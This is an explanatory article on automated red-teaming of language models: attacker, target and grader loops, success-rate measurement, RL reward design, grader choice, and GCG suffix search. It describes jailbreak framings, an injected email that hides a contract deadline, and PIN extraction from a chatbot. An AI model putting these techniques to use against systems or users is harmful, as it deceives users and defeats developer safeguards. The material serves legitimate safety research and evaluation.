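# Automated red-teaming that rewards attackers for the target model's responses

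## What an automated attacker is and how it learns

Automated red-teaming uses one AI model, or a search procedure, to find inputs that make another AI model misbehave. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, at first had people type awkward or deceptive requests and note which replies went wrong. People still find kinds of failure that machines miss, but their time is expensive and they can try only a small fraction of what millions of users will type. An automated attacker can generate hundreds of thousands of test inputs.

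Such a system has three parts. The *target* is the model under attack, which many papers call the victim or the defender. It may be a chatbot or an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The *attacker* writes the inputs. The *grader* scores what the target does in response. It can be as simple as a short program that checks whether a reply contains a social security number, an example from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the first paper to describe the whole loop. Other graders are classifiers (models that sort text into categories) or large language models with written instructions for judging.

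### One round of the loop

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) divides a round into four steps. For a chatbot trained not to write fake doctor's notes, the steps would go as follows.

1. The attacker writes an input. It might ask for the note as a prop for a short film.
2. The target receives the input and responds.
3. The grader looks at the input and the response together and returns a number, the *reward*. Here that could be 1 if the reply contains a usable note and 0 if it does not. Yun and colleagues use the probability, according to a classifier, that the response is harmful.
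4. A training algorithm adjusts the attacker's parameters, so that inputs like those that earned a high reward become more likely.

Then the next round begins. In the simplest version, the target stays the same throughout, but in self-play it trains alongside the attacker. The four steps use only the target's responses to inputs, not its inner workings, so the method also works on models that outsiders can reach only through a website or a programming interface.

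When the target is an agent, its response includes actions as well as words. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), for instance, the grader examines the record of the agent's steps and the state of its environment afterwards. An agent can delete a file and then write a final message that seems harmless, so a grader that read only the message would miss the deletion.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

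The film-prop request is a *jailbreak*, a user input that gets a model to give help its developers want it to refuse. The user is the adversary, and any harm lies in the help the user gets.

In a *prompt injection*, an instruction from a less trusted source overrides the instructions that the model ought to follow. The victim is often the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild case. A user asks an assistant to check the inbox for anything urgent. A marketing email from the attacker contains an instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a tidy summary and misses the deadline.

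That injection is *indirect*, because it arrives in material the agent reads while working. In *GPT-Red*, an account of OpenAI's large-scale automated attacker, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) also train on *direct* injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. For example, a user might talk a shop's chatbot into revealing a PIN that the developer told it to keep secret. Direct injections are close to jailbreaks, since both come from the user, but a direct injection targets an instruction in one particular application, while a jailbreak targets a general policy about what the model will help with.

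The difference affects grading. Code can often check whether an agent marked an email as read or a chatbot printed a PIN, but deciding whether a reply gives real help with something harmful usually takes judgment.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure of an attacker is its *attack success rate*, a term with two meanings. The per-attempt rate is the share of attempts that the grader counts as failures of the target. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, where a scenario is one task with one harmful goal. Wallace and colleagues report both under the same name.

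The share of attempts that succeed can be much lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Against the most robust, Claude Opus 4.5, only 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports a similar gap for an automated attacker in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5, which had its reasoning mode on and no extra safeguards. Shade succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and in 7 of the 40 scenarios.

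Some of the gap is plain arithmetic. If each attempt at a scenario has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 98% chance over 392 attempts. But the formula does not fit the Sonnet 5 figures well. With $p=0.003$ and $K=200$, it gives about 45%, or 18 scenarios out of 40, but Shade broke 7. The successes must have been concentrated in a few scenarios where the target was weak, while in most of the others all 200 attempts failed. A per-attempt rate doesn't show this unevenness because it averages across scenarios.

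A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% using the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, while its rival scored 31% using a single response. They also gave an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 160 supposedly harmful prompts without any jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each, at a setting that makes the model's output more random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success.

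The success rate also depends on the attacker. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same target, Sonnet 5, in the same 40 scenarios, again with reasoning on and no extra safeguards, it succeeded in 19.47% of attempts and at least once in 36 of the scenarios.

### How reinforcement learning trains the attacker

In reinforcement learning, a learner produces something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Four ideas from reinforcement learning recur in work on automated attackers.

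An attacker's **policy** is its probability distribution over texts, $p_\theta(x)$, which gives the probability that an attacker with parameters $\theta$ writes the attack $x$. The attacker is a language model, so it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Training changes $\theta$, which changes how likely each attack is.

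**Expected reward.** The attacker's basic objective is its average score,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big],$$

where $y$ is the target's response, $p_\phi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the target's distribution over responses to $x$, $r(x,y)$ is the grader's reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. There are two averages because chance enters twice: the attacker may write many different attacks, and the target may answer the same attack differently each time. The reward need not be a plain yes or no. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes one with three levels, in which a well-formatted attack that fails earns slightly more than the minimum and a well-formatted attack that succeeds earns a lot.

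**The KL penalty.** An attacker that maximizes expected reward and nothing else has no reason to vary its attacks, or even to write sensible language. Perez and colleagues trained an attacker to ask questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot. At the weakest penalty they tried, it got such a reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", most of them versions of asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The usual remedy is to charge the attacker for drifting away from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, normally the language model it started from:

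$$J(\theta)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the attacker favors texts that the reference model would rarely write. The number $\beta$ sets the price. Yun and colleagues give the policy that solves this problem exactly:

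$$p^*(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(\bar r(x)/\beta\big),$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of attack $x$ over the target's possible responses, and $\propto$ means "proportional to". Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two attacks, one with an average reward of 0.9 and the other 0.1. At $\beta=1$ the ideal attacker writes the better one about twice as often. At $\beta=0.1$ it writes it about 3,000 times as often, and for practical purposes the weaker attack has disappeared. The penalty thus does two jobs, keeping attacks close to ordinary language and slowing the slide into repetition, and a builder who loosens it to get more successes pays on both counts.

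**Group-relative advantage.** The attacker still needs to know which of its attacks to favor, and a raw reward is a poor guide. A score of 0.6 is excellent on a goal where other attempts get 0.1 and disappointing where they get 0.9. One common solution, from a method with the name group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is to write a group of $G$ attacks on the same goal and compare them with each other:

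$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attack $i$, $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards (how widely they spread), and $A_i$ is the advantage. Training raises the probability of attacks with a positive advantage and lowers that of attacks with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If one attack in a group of eight succeeds (reward 1) and seven fail (reward 0), the success gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a current system of this type, in which one component proposes goals, the attacker expands each goal into several candidate attacks, and a group-relative update follows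 once the target has responded and the scorer has assigned rewards.

### Attackers that learn in other ways

Some attackers are search algorithms rather than trained models. Gradient search uses the target's parameters to estimate which token swaps in a string would make a harmful answer more likely, and it often produces text that no person would write. Evolutionary search alters and recombines a population of attacks and keeps those that score best. A third approach prompts a model to revise its attacks without changing the model's parameters. The attacker in *Agent Hacks Agents* uses the record and outcome of each attempt to choose the next.

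Wallace and colleagues object that token-level search often requires access to the target's internals, needs many queries and transfers poorly to new models, though they regard it as a complement to their approach. In practice, some attackers combine methods from different families. Their attacker learns by reinforcement learning and can also test drafts on the target before submitting a final attack. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, they found that revising an attack in sequence succeeded in more cases than the same number of independent attempts. Shade also combines search with reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. All of these methods optimize for whatever their score rewards, so a badly chosen score misdirects an evolutionary search as much as a trained model.

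### What the attacks are for

People build automated attackers either to evaluate a model or to supply training data that makes it more robust, and a set of attacks that serves one purpose can be nearly useless for the other.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between two uses of red-teaming in evaluation, as a measurement and as an "existence proof", which only has to show that a failure can happen. One real success is enough for an existence proof, even if the attacker found it by repeating a single trick ten thousand times. Claiming that one model is safer than another requires a measurement, with comparable scenarios, the same number of attempts, and a grader that makes the same errors on both models.

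Training data has to be plentiful and, above all, varied. Yun and colleagues show that an earlier type of attacker, though designed to seek variety, kept asking for ways to find out where somebody lives. A model trained on a thousand such requests learns to refuse requests for home addresses and not much else. Difficulty matters as well. An attack that succeeds every time is very useful in an evaluation, but it is poor training material if the target also learns by comparing its own attempts within a group, because none of those attempts shows what resisting would look like.

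The same attack can't be used for both training and testing, because a model's success against an attack it has trained on is little evidence of how it will handle a new one. When OpenAI trained its model GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of the attacks by average success rate, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

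## Scoring the prompt or scoring the response

Once a builder knows what the attacks are for, they have to decide what to reward the attacker for. The grader can score either the attack text or the target's response to it. When a crude request gets a harmful answer, both scores are high and the choice hardly matters. Over many rounds of training, though, the two scoring methods can produce very different attackers.

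### Two rewards

A *prompt-form reward* is a number $g(x)$ computed from the attack text $x$ without running the target. It might be a classifier's probability that $x$ is a harmful request, or a measure of how closely $x$ resembles known jailbreaks.

A *response reward* starts from a score $s(x,y)$ for the target's response $y$. Since responses vary, the worth of an attack is an average over them:

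$$R_\phi(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,s(x,y)\,\big].$$

If $s$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, $R_\phi(x)$ is the probability that $x$ makes the target fail. In practice, the system estimates this probability from one response or a few. With a single response, an attack that works 30% of the time gets zero reward about 70% of the time.

Both $g(x)$ and $R_\phi(x)$ depend on the attack text. Only $R_\phi(x)$ also depends on $\phi$, the target's parameters. This matters for what the attacker becomes. If $g(x)$ takes the place of the average reward in Yun and colleagues' formula for the ideal attacker, the result is

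$$p^*(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(g(x)/\beta\big),$$

and the target has dropped out altogether. The same attacker would come out of training whether its builder meant to test a small research model or the most robust product on the market.

### Four invented prompts

Suppose an attacker can write four prompts, with these made-up figures:

| Prompt | Prompt-harm score | Chance that the target fails |
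|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.60 |

A reward based on the prompt's form favors A and B, and a hundred tries split evenly between them produce about 1.5 failures. A reward based on the response favors C and D, and a hundred tries produce about 45 failures.

In a third case, the grader receives both the prompt and the response but bases its score mostly on the prompt. This is easy to miss because the target does run and the grader does receive its response. If the score is an even mix of the two columns, A gets 0.485, B gets 0.455, and C and D get 0.35 each, so training still favors A and B. C and D take the top two places only when the prompt's share of the score drops to about a third. One check is to keep an alarming prompt fixed and replace a harmful response with a refusal. If the score barely changes, the reward is effectively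 prompt-form.

The example deliberately makes the gap wide by having alarming prompts do worst. If alarming prompts were also the ones that worked, both rewards would pick the same attacks. Testing is needed to show how the two columns relate in real targets.

### The first response-rewarded attacker

Perez and colleagues scored replies from the start. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. A smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots, estimated the probability $r$ that a reply was offensive, given the question before it. The reward was $-\log(1-r)$, which keeps rising as $r$ approaches 1, from 0.7 at $r=0.5$ to 2.3 at $r=0.9$ and 4.6 at $r=0.99$.

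The same classifier also scored the questions, so the experiment gives a rough idea of how far a prompt-form reward would have gone astray.

| Source of the questions | Offensive questions | Offensive replies | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker before training | 2.3% | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Paid human adversaries | 35.6% | 11.7% | 69.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest KL penalty | 13.5% | 13.9% | 60.5% |
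| Reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 19.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 18.9% | 42.3% | 23.3% |

A reward for offensive questions would have ranked the human-written ones highest. They were offensive nearly twice as often as questions from the attacker with the weakest penalty, but drew offensive replies about a quarter as often. Between the last two rows, the rate of offensive replies rose by half, although the questions became no more offensive. The attacker had found a mild question about being invisible that this chatbot handled badly.

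The last column shows the price: as the KL penalty weakened, variety collapsed. A response reward does nothing to prevent that.

Perez and colleagues found a strong correlation between how often a method's questions were offensive and how often the chatbot's replies were. Offensive questions were also more likely than inoffensive ones to get offensive replies. For this chatbot, a reward based only on the wording of the questions would probably have beaten choosing questions at random, but it would have missed most of what reinforcement learning gained.

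Newer systems still score the target's response but use a different grader. Wallace and colleagues want an attack that achieves its goal when the target encounters it. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, one language model writes a scoring rubric for each goal, and another uses it to judge the target's reply.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for response rewards rests on four claims:

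1. Training makes an attacker write more of whatever scores well.
2. Targets handle most alarming prompts properly.
3. Some harmless-looking prompts make targets fail.
4. Which prompts succeed depends on the target, and changes when the target does.

If all four claims hold, an attacker rewarded for the form of its prompts drifts towards the requests that the target is best prepared for, and retraining the target doesn't redirect it. The first claim describes reinforcement learning, but the other three need evidence.

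Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison on alarming prompts in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They sent about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and used a language model to judge whether each of 41,944 responses complied with a malicious intent. The prompts came from public datasets that labeled 53% of them malicious. At least 93% of the responses to those prompts were safe.

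That figure should be discounted somewhat. About five in six of the malicious labels mark a prompt injection rather than a harmful request, and an injection sent to a model with no application around it to subvert may ask for nothing dangerous. The models were also fairly small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. In a more direct test in the same study, Mishra and colleagues ran five off-the-shelf safety classifiers on the prompts alone, in effect testing five ready-made prompt-form rewards. In the test set, 3.6% of all prompt–response pairs were harmful. Among the pairs whose prompt a classifier flagged, the share was between 5% and 8% for four of the classifiers, barely better than picking at random. For Prompt-Guard-2, the share was 38%.

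In the same test, between 16% and 64% of the harmful responses, depending on the classifier, came from prompts that the classifier had not flagged as harmful. An attacker trained on that classifier's score would have received little reward for writing those prompts.

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, saw something similar in a trained attacker's prompts. They rewarded the attacker when a classifier judged GPT-2-xl's output toxic, and added a bonus for variety. Toxic output rose from under 1% without prompting to an average of 31%, and the prompts were "relatively benign compared to the completions". That description of the prompts is based on a small sample, and GPT-2-xl is an old model that was never trained to refuse. The result shows that a bland prompt can bring out toxic text, but it is little evidence of whether one can get past a modern model's refusals.

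The evidence that success depends on the target is stronger. In Mishra and colleagues' data, 509 prompts made at least one of the seven models respond harmfully. Of these, 159 worked on exactly one model and only 18 worked on all seven. Some failures were specific to a model family, with 43 prompts working on all three of Google's Gemma models and no others. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested one trained attacker on three targets of about 8 billion parameters each. Its attacks succeeded 32% of the time on one target, 68% on another and 90% on the third, so no single score for a prompt can be right for all three.

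Retraining the target has the same effect as switching to another one. If the developers of the invented target fix its weakness to D so that D works 2% of the time, D's response reward falls from 0.60 to 0.02 and C becomes the attacker's best option. The prompt-harm scores don't change. Tan and colleagues argue that earlier automated red-teaming in general had this problem, with fixed, generic criteria steering attackers away from the target's actual weaknesses.

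### When the grader follows the prompt

In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) searched for six-token prompts by following gradients back through a safety classifier and the target, both built on Google's LaMDA model. The classifier received the prompt as context for judging the response, and the search sometimes unintentionally found prompts that triggered the classifier even though the response was safe.

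Their remedy was to hide the prompt, so that the classifier always received the word "Hi" in its place. They then checked both versions with a larger, independent classifier:

| Share of attempts yielding a unique prompt that drew an unsafe response | Classifier receives prompt and response | Classifier receives response only |
|---|---|---|
| According to the training classifier, given both texts | 71% | 24% |
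| According to the independent classifier, given both texts | 33% | 42% |
| According to the independent classifier, given the response only | 12% | 57% |

The original version looks three times as good by its own training score but does worse on both independent checks. Its prompts were also more toxic, averaging 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 for the version with the prompt hidden. The comparison is close to controlled, although Wichers and colleagues tuned the settings of each version separately.

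Hiding the prompt from the scorer doesn't always help. Against a target with extra safety training, the original version succeeded in 20% of attempts and the response-only version in 3%, as judged by the independent classifier from the response. One possible reason is that when nearly every response is safe, the prompt's influence on the score still gives the search a signal to follow. Judging a response correctly also requires context, since "Yes, I agree" is harmless after a remark about the weather but not after a racist slur. Perez and colleagues tried classifiers that ignored the earlier conversation and found them inaccurate.

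Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of this trade-off in *SEA-SafeguardBench*. They tested LlamaGuard-3 8B, a model built to screen prompts and responses, on examples in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. When the prompt was harmful but the response was safe, the guard labeled both harmful in 4% of cases if it was given the prompt while judging the response, and in 1% if it was not. When both were harmful, it flagged the prompt but passed the response as safe in 16% of cases with the prompt and 26% without. With the prompt, it passed both as safe in another 25%. So when the guard labels a prompt harmful, having it judge the response without that prompt reduces false alarms but misses more harmful responses.

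Their most worrying result for red-teaming is that the guard misclassified more than 99% of pairs in which a safe prompt drew a harmful response, as prompt D does. It often labeled both the prompt and the response safe. The safe prompts don't seem to be the cause, since they had little effect on the guard's verdicts about responses. Still, an attacker rewarded for responses that a guard like this flags would rarely get a reward for these pairs, which are its most valuable discoveries.

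### Imitating known attacks

Many builders begin by fine-tuning a model on a collection $D$ of existing jailbreaks. The training maximizes

$$\sum_{x\in D}\log p_\theta(x),$$

the log-probability that the attacker assigns to those texts. Nobody calls this a reward, but it works as selection by form. An attack counts as good if it resembles the collection, and the current target plays no part.

A collection of attacks can contain some information about the target if it includes only attacks that worked on it. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned an attacker on questions that had already drawn offensive replies from their chatbot. Its success rate per question rose from 3.7% to 8.7%, well short of what reinforcement learning reached. In another experiment, with a smaller attacker, they put examples of earlier questions into its instructions and increasingly favored the ones that had worked best.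 The share of offensive questions rose from 6.8% to 36.1%, while the share of offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%. The attacker seems to have copied the tone of the successful questions more closely than the features that made them work.

An attacker model needs more than a willingness to write harmful text. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two attackers based on 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The first had only had its refusals removed. The second was trained by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, with a reward that included a score for GPT-4.1's responses. With up to five turns of conversation per goal, the first attacker got a harmful response from GPT-4.1 on 55% of the goals in HarmBench, a standard test set, and the second on 91%. With a single message, the figures were 25.5% and 79.5%.

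### Where scoring the prompt makes sense

Scoring the prompt requires no queries to the target, which helps when the target is slow, expensive or rate-limited, or when each attempt means running an agent through a long task.

A score based on the prompt alone can therefore serve as a pre-screen, provided that it predicts whether the target will fail rather than how alarming the prompt looks. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on prompts and responses from the seven models, then tested them with the response withheld. The best classifier on prompts alone caught 61% of all harmful prompt-response pairs, and 48% of the pairs it flagged were harmful. Out of 10,000 attempts containing 356 failures, a screen with those rates would send only about 460 to the target and keep about 220 of the failures. The roughly 140 failures it missed would be the ones hardest to predict from the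 prompt, which may make them the most worth finding. The screen's accuracy also depends on labels for particular models' responses, so it goes out of date as the target changes.

Some systems add a prompt score to a response reward to give the attacker direct feedback on its own writing. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a response score does not provide this, so they add a separate score for whether the prompt is coherent, sticks to the assigned goal and follows the assigned strategy, but not for whether it sounds dangerous.

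When the target is an input filter, its output is a verdict on the prompt. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* describes attacks on a detector of personal information. The attacker has to work a given value, such as a phone number, into a text so that the detector overlooks it, and the reward is based on the detector's confidence on each token. Although the detector receives only the attack text, this is a response reward by the definitions used here, because the score comes from running the target and would change if the detector were retrained. The reward is meaningful only if the text actually contains the given value.

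Many deployed systems place an input filter in front of a chatbot, and one reward can cover both stages. In the same paper, a request that the filter blocks earns nothing. An attack that passes the filter and gets a reply can earn an intermediate reward even if it has not yet achieved its goal. Without this intermediate reward, a blocked request and a refusal from the chatbot would score the same, and the attacker would get no credit for learning to pass the filter.

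## Choosing a grader for the target's responses

Programs, classifiers and language-model judges all score what the target did. Builders can also score the probability that the target assigns to a chosen text, which measures how close the target is to producing that particular text. Many jailbreak methods since 2023 have relied on this probability.

### Exact checks

AgentDojo is a test environment in which agents handle banking, travel, workplace and Slack tasks while reading material that may contain injected instructions. For each injection, a short function checks afterwards whether the agent took the injected action with the right details, such as sending an email to the attacker's address. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses the result as the core of the reward for AutoInject, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The check requires knowing what the agent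 did, but not access to the model's internals. It takes almost no compute, unlike running the agent. Its drawback for training is that it returns only 0 or 1, and it almost always returns 0 early on.

An exact check finds only what its programmer anticipated. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from researchers at NVIDIA, gives examples from garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner whose detectors mostly search for text patterns. The malware detector only checks whether a reply contains code, because whether code is malicious often depends on who runs it and why. An attacker trained on that detector learned to ask vaguely for a security script. The replies often contained some code, so the attacker was rewarded. The detector also missed code in languages it has no patterns for, such as PowerShell.

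### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier estimates the probability that a response is unsafe, using only the text and little compute. StrongREJECT, a popular grader of this type, is a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters. Its score can also show the attacker which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding.

Graders typically mistake an agreeable tone for harmful help. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, attacked four models, labeled 800 responses by hand and compared their labels with the scores from three common graders, including StrongREJECT. On Gemma-2, attacks that really succeeded about 10% of the time could appear to succeed nearly 40% of the time. The graders handled outright refusals correctly but misjudged replies that began by agreeing and then stopped short or went off topic. For example, one request asked how to plant a bomb on a plane, and the reply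 gave gardening advice on choosing and watering seeds. StrongREJECT, the most accurate of the three graders, scored that reply 0.93 out of 1 for harm.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four safety judges did only slightly better than chance on the outputs of attacked models. The test was unusually hard because it contained only outputs that another judge had already flagged.

A classifier also applies one general policy to every response. If the attacker's goal is fraud advice and the target produces an insult, the classifier may well give the response a high score. This is a minor problem for jailbreaks, but it makes a general classifier unusable for prompt injections.

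### A separate rule for every goal

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that no general grader can tell from some replies whether an injection worked. For example, a reply that urges the user to exercise every day is good if the user asked for encouragement, but a failure if the instruction came from a web page that the assistant was summarizing. The same is true of a reply that contains a link or sounds like a pirate.

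Beutel and colleagues generate a grading criterion along with each goal. A language model writes hundreds of pairs, each with an instruction for the attacker (persuade the user to exercise daily) and a criterion for the grader ("urges daily exercise"). After an attack, a judge model assesses whether the target's reply meets the criterion, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes". They call this a *rule-based reward*, though the rule is a sentence that a language model interprets, not code.

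Attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 were trained against GPT-4 Turbo with injections hidden in web pages. They were then tested on new goals, with the injections hidden in function call results. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time. Three trained versions, which differed mainly in how their training encouraged variety, succeeded 32%, 35% and 42% of the time. Generated criteria also determined success in the test, so a systematic fault in them would inflate the result. For example, a reply that merely warns the user about an injected instruction might satisfy a loosely worded criterion.

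For jailbreaks, Beutel and colleagues wanted attacks that both met the specific goal and broke a general safety policy, so they averaged the goal's rule-based score with the score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general safety classifier.

| Attacker | Success according to the Moderation API | Success according to the goal's own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the Moderation score alone | 96% | 0% |
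| Rewarded for both, one attack per goal | 89% | 15% |
| Rewarded for both, a series of varied attacks per goal | 79–86% | 3% |

The attackers mostly learned to raise the Moderation API score and ignored the goal. Averaging the two scores makes this easy, because a response with a perfect Moderation score and a zero on the rule still earns 0.5. Multiplying them, which Beutel and colleagues mention as an alternative, would give that response zero, but it would also leave the attacker with almost no reward early in training, when few responses score well on both. The problem did not arise in the injection experiments, where the rule was the only measure of success.

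### Rubrics for goals that have no grader

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* extends the per-goal approach to cases where nobody has a good evaluator at training time. For each goal, a large language model, Qwen3-235B, uses a description of the goal to write a rubric of five yes/no questions about the target's response. A "yes" means that the harm occurred. Which model writes the rubric seems to matter little. When GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-235B each wrote rubrics and applied them to old garak data, they agreed with garak's detectors to a similar degree.

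The researchers tried two judges during training, a separate 8-billion-parameter model (Qwen3-8B) and the target itself. The target was generally the better choice, but size alone could explain this. The three targets were Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and the much larger Mixtral-8x22B. For the first, the two judges are the same model, and for the other two, the target is the larger judge. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that a model is good at recognizing its own failures. A target that doesn't recognize some kind of harm might both produce it and judge it safe, which would hide the failures a red team most wants to find.

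The attacker, also a Qwen3-8B, trained on 15 goals, mostly kinds of offensive content. The tests used both those goals, with new prompts, and goals it had never trained on, such as generating malware or importing software packages that don't exist.

| Attacker | Success on training goals | Success on new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Best version by validation score | 85% | 29.4% |
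| Best version trained against Qwen3-8B | not given | 37.8% |

The results for the training goals were scored with the same rubrics that supplied the reward, though by a larger judge. The results for the new goals were scored by garak's detectors, which played no part in training, so they are a more independent test, and they show a much smaller gain. The shortfall reflects both the unfamiliar goals and the change of grader, and the experiment can't separate the two. On a few new goals, both attackers scored zero because the automatic prompt-writing step had altered the goal, so the attacker was pursuing a different goal from the one the detector measured. All of these results come from single training runs.

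Rubric judges are the most flexible graders and among the most expensive. In this experiment, one machine with eight H100 processors trained the attacker, and a second machine of the same size only ran the judge. Safety-trained judges also sometimes refuse to evaluate harmful text. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by writing the first words of the judge's reply. They also have the judge give its reasoning before its verdict.

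### The likelihood of an agreeable opening

Against a well-defended target, every grader described so far may score thousands of attempts near zero. But even while the target refuses every time, small changes to the prompt raise or lower its probability of giving a different response, and a search can use those shifts as a signal.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built the best-known method of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the target is likely to begin its reply with an agreeable sentence that restates the request. With $x$ for the request plus the added string and $o$ for the opening, the search minimizes

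$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log p_\phi(o\mid x).$$

1. The search computes the gradient of the loss at each added token, which gives a rough estimate of how every possible replacement would change the loss.
2. It shortlists the most promising replacements at each position.
3. It draws a batch of candidate strings, typically 512, each with a single replacement from the shortlist.
4. It computes the exact loss of every candidate, keeps the best one, and starts again, typically for 500 rounds.

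The first step requires the target's parameters. To attack a closed model, the builder has to run the search on open models and hope that the resulting string also works on the closed one.

Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of the response rather than one complete harmful answer, because the target might find many other wordings more natural and the resulting string would work for only one request. They expected that once a model had begun to comply, it would probably continue. Their opening repeats the request because an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" a very likely first word. Against Vicuna, an open model of the time, the method produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviors.

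### Why a likely opening is not a harmful answer

The chance of a harmful response splits into two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=P(o\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid o,x)+P(\text{not }o\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid \text{not }o,x).$$

GCG increases only $P(o\mid x)$, the probability of the opening. If the opening has a 60% chance of appearing but leads to real help only 5% of the time, it adds 3 percentage points to the chance of real help. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GCG found a string that gave the opening a probability of over 60% on a Gemma model, but the model then completed its reply harmlessly.

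The hand-labeled responses from Zhu and colleagues suggest that such cases are common. GCG failed about 90% of the time on each of the four models, but in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused, while Gemma-2 almost always gave an incomplete or off-target answer. As the loss fell, empty compliance increasingly replaced refusals, so the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then skipped the search and wrote the opening into the target's reply, which is equivalent to perfectly optimizing GCG's objective. Failure rates remained high, so a better optimizer would not have helped much.

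The target can also be unlikely to produce the standard opening. Llama-3 tends to begin with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", and dropping "Sure" from the opening lowered the loss and raised the success rate. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose AdvPrefix, which chooses openings for each target based on how often the target goes on to give a harmful answer after the opening and how likely it is to produce the opening at all. These are the two factors in the first term of the formula. With the new openings, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%, as measured by the researchers' own stricter judge.

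For prompt injections the mismatch is worse. An injection succeeds only if the agent makes a particular tool call with particular parameters, and Chen and colleagues point out that a higher probability of complying does not imply the right call. An agent that cheerfully agrees and then emails the wrong address has not carried out the attack. They compare attacks on two small open models in AgentDojo:

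| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain injected instruction | 11.2% | 6.7% |
| GCG | 23.0% | 20.2% |
| Random changes to the best string so far, chosen by a feedback model | 30.0% | 26.3% |
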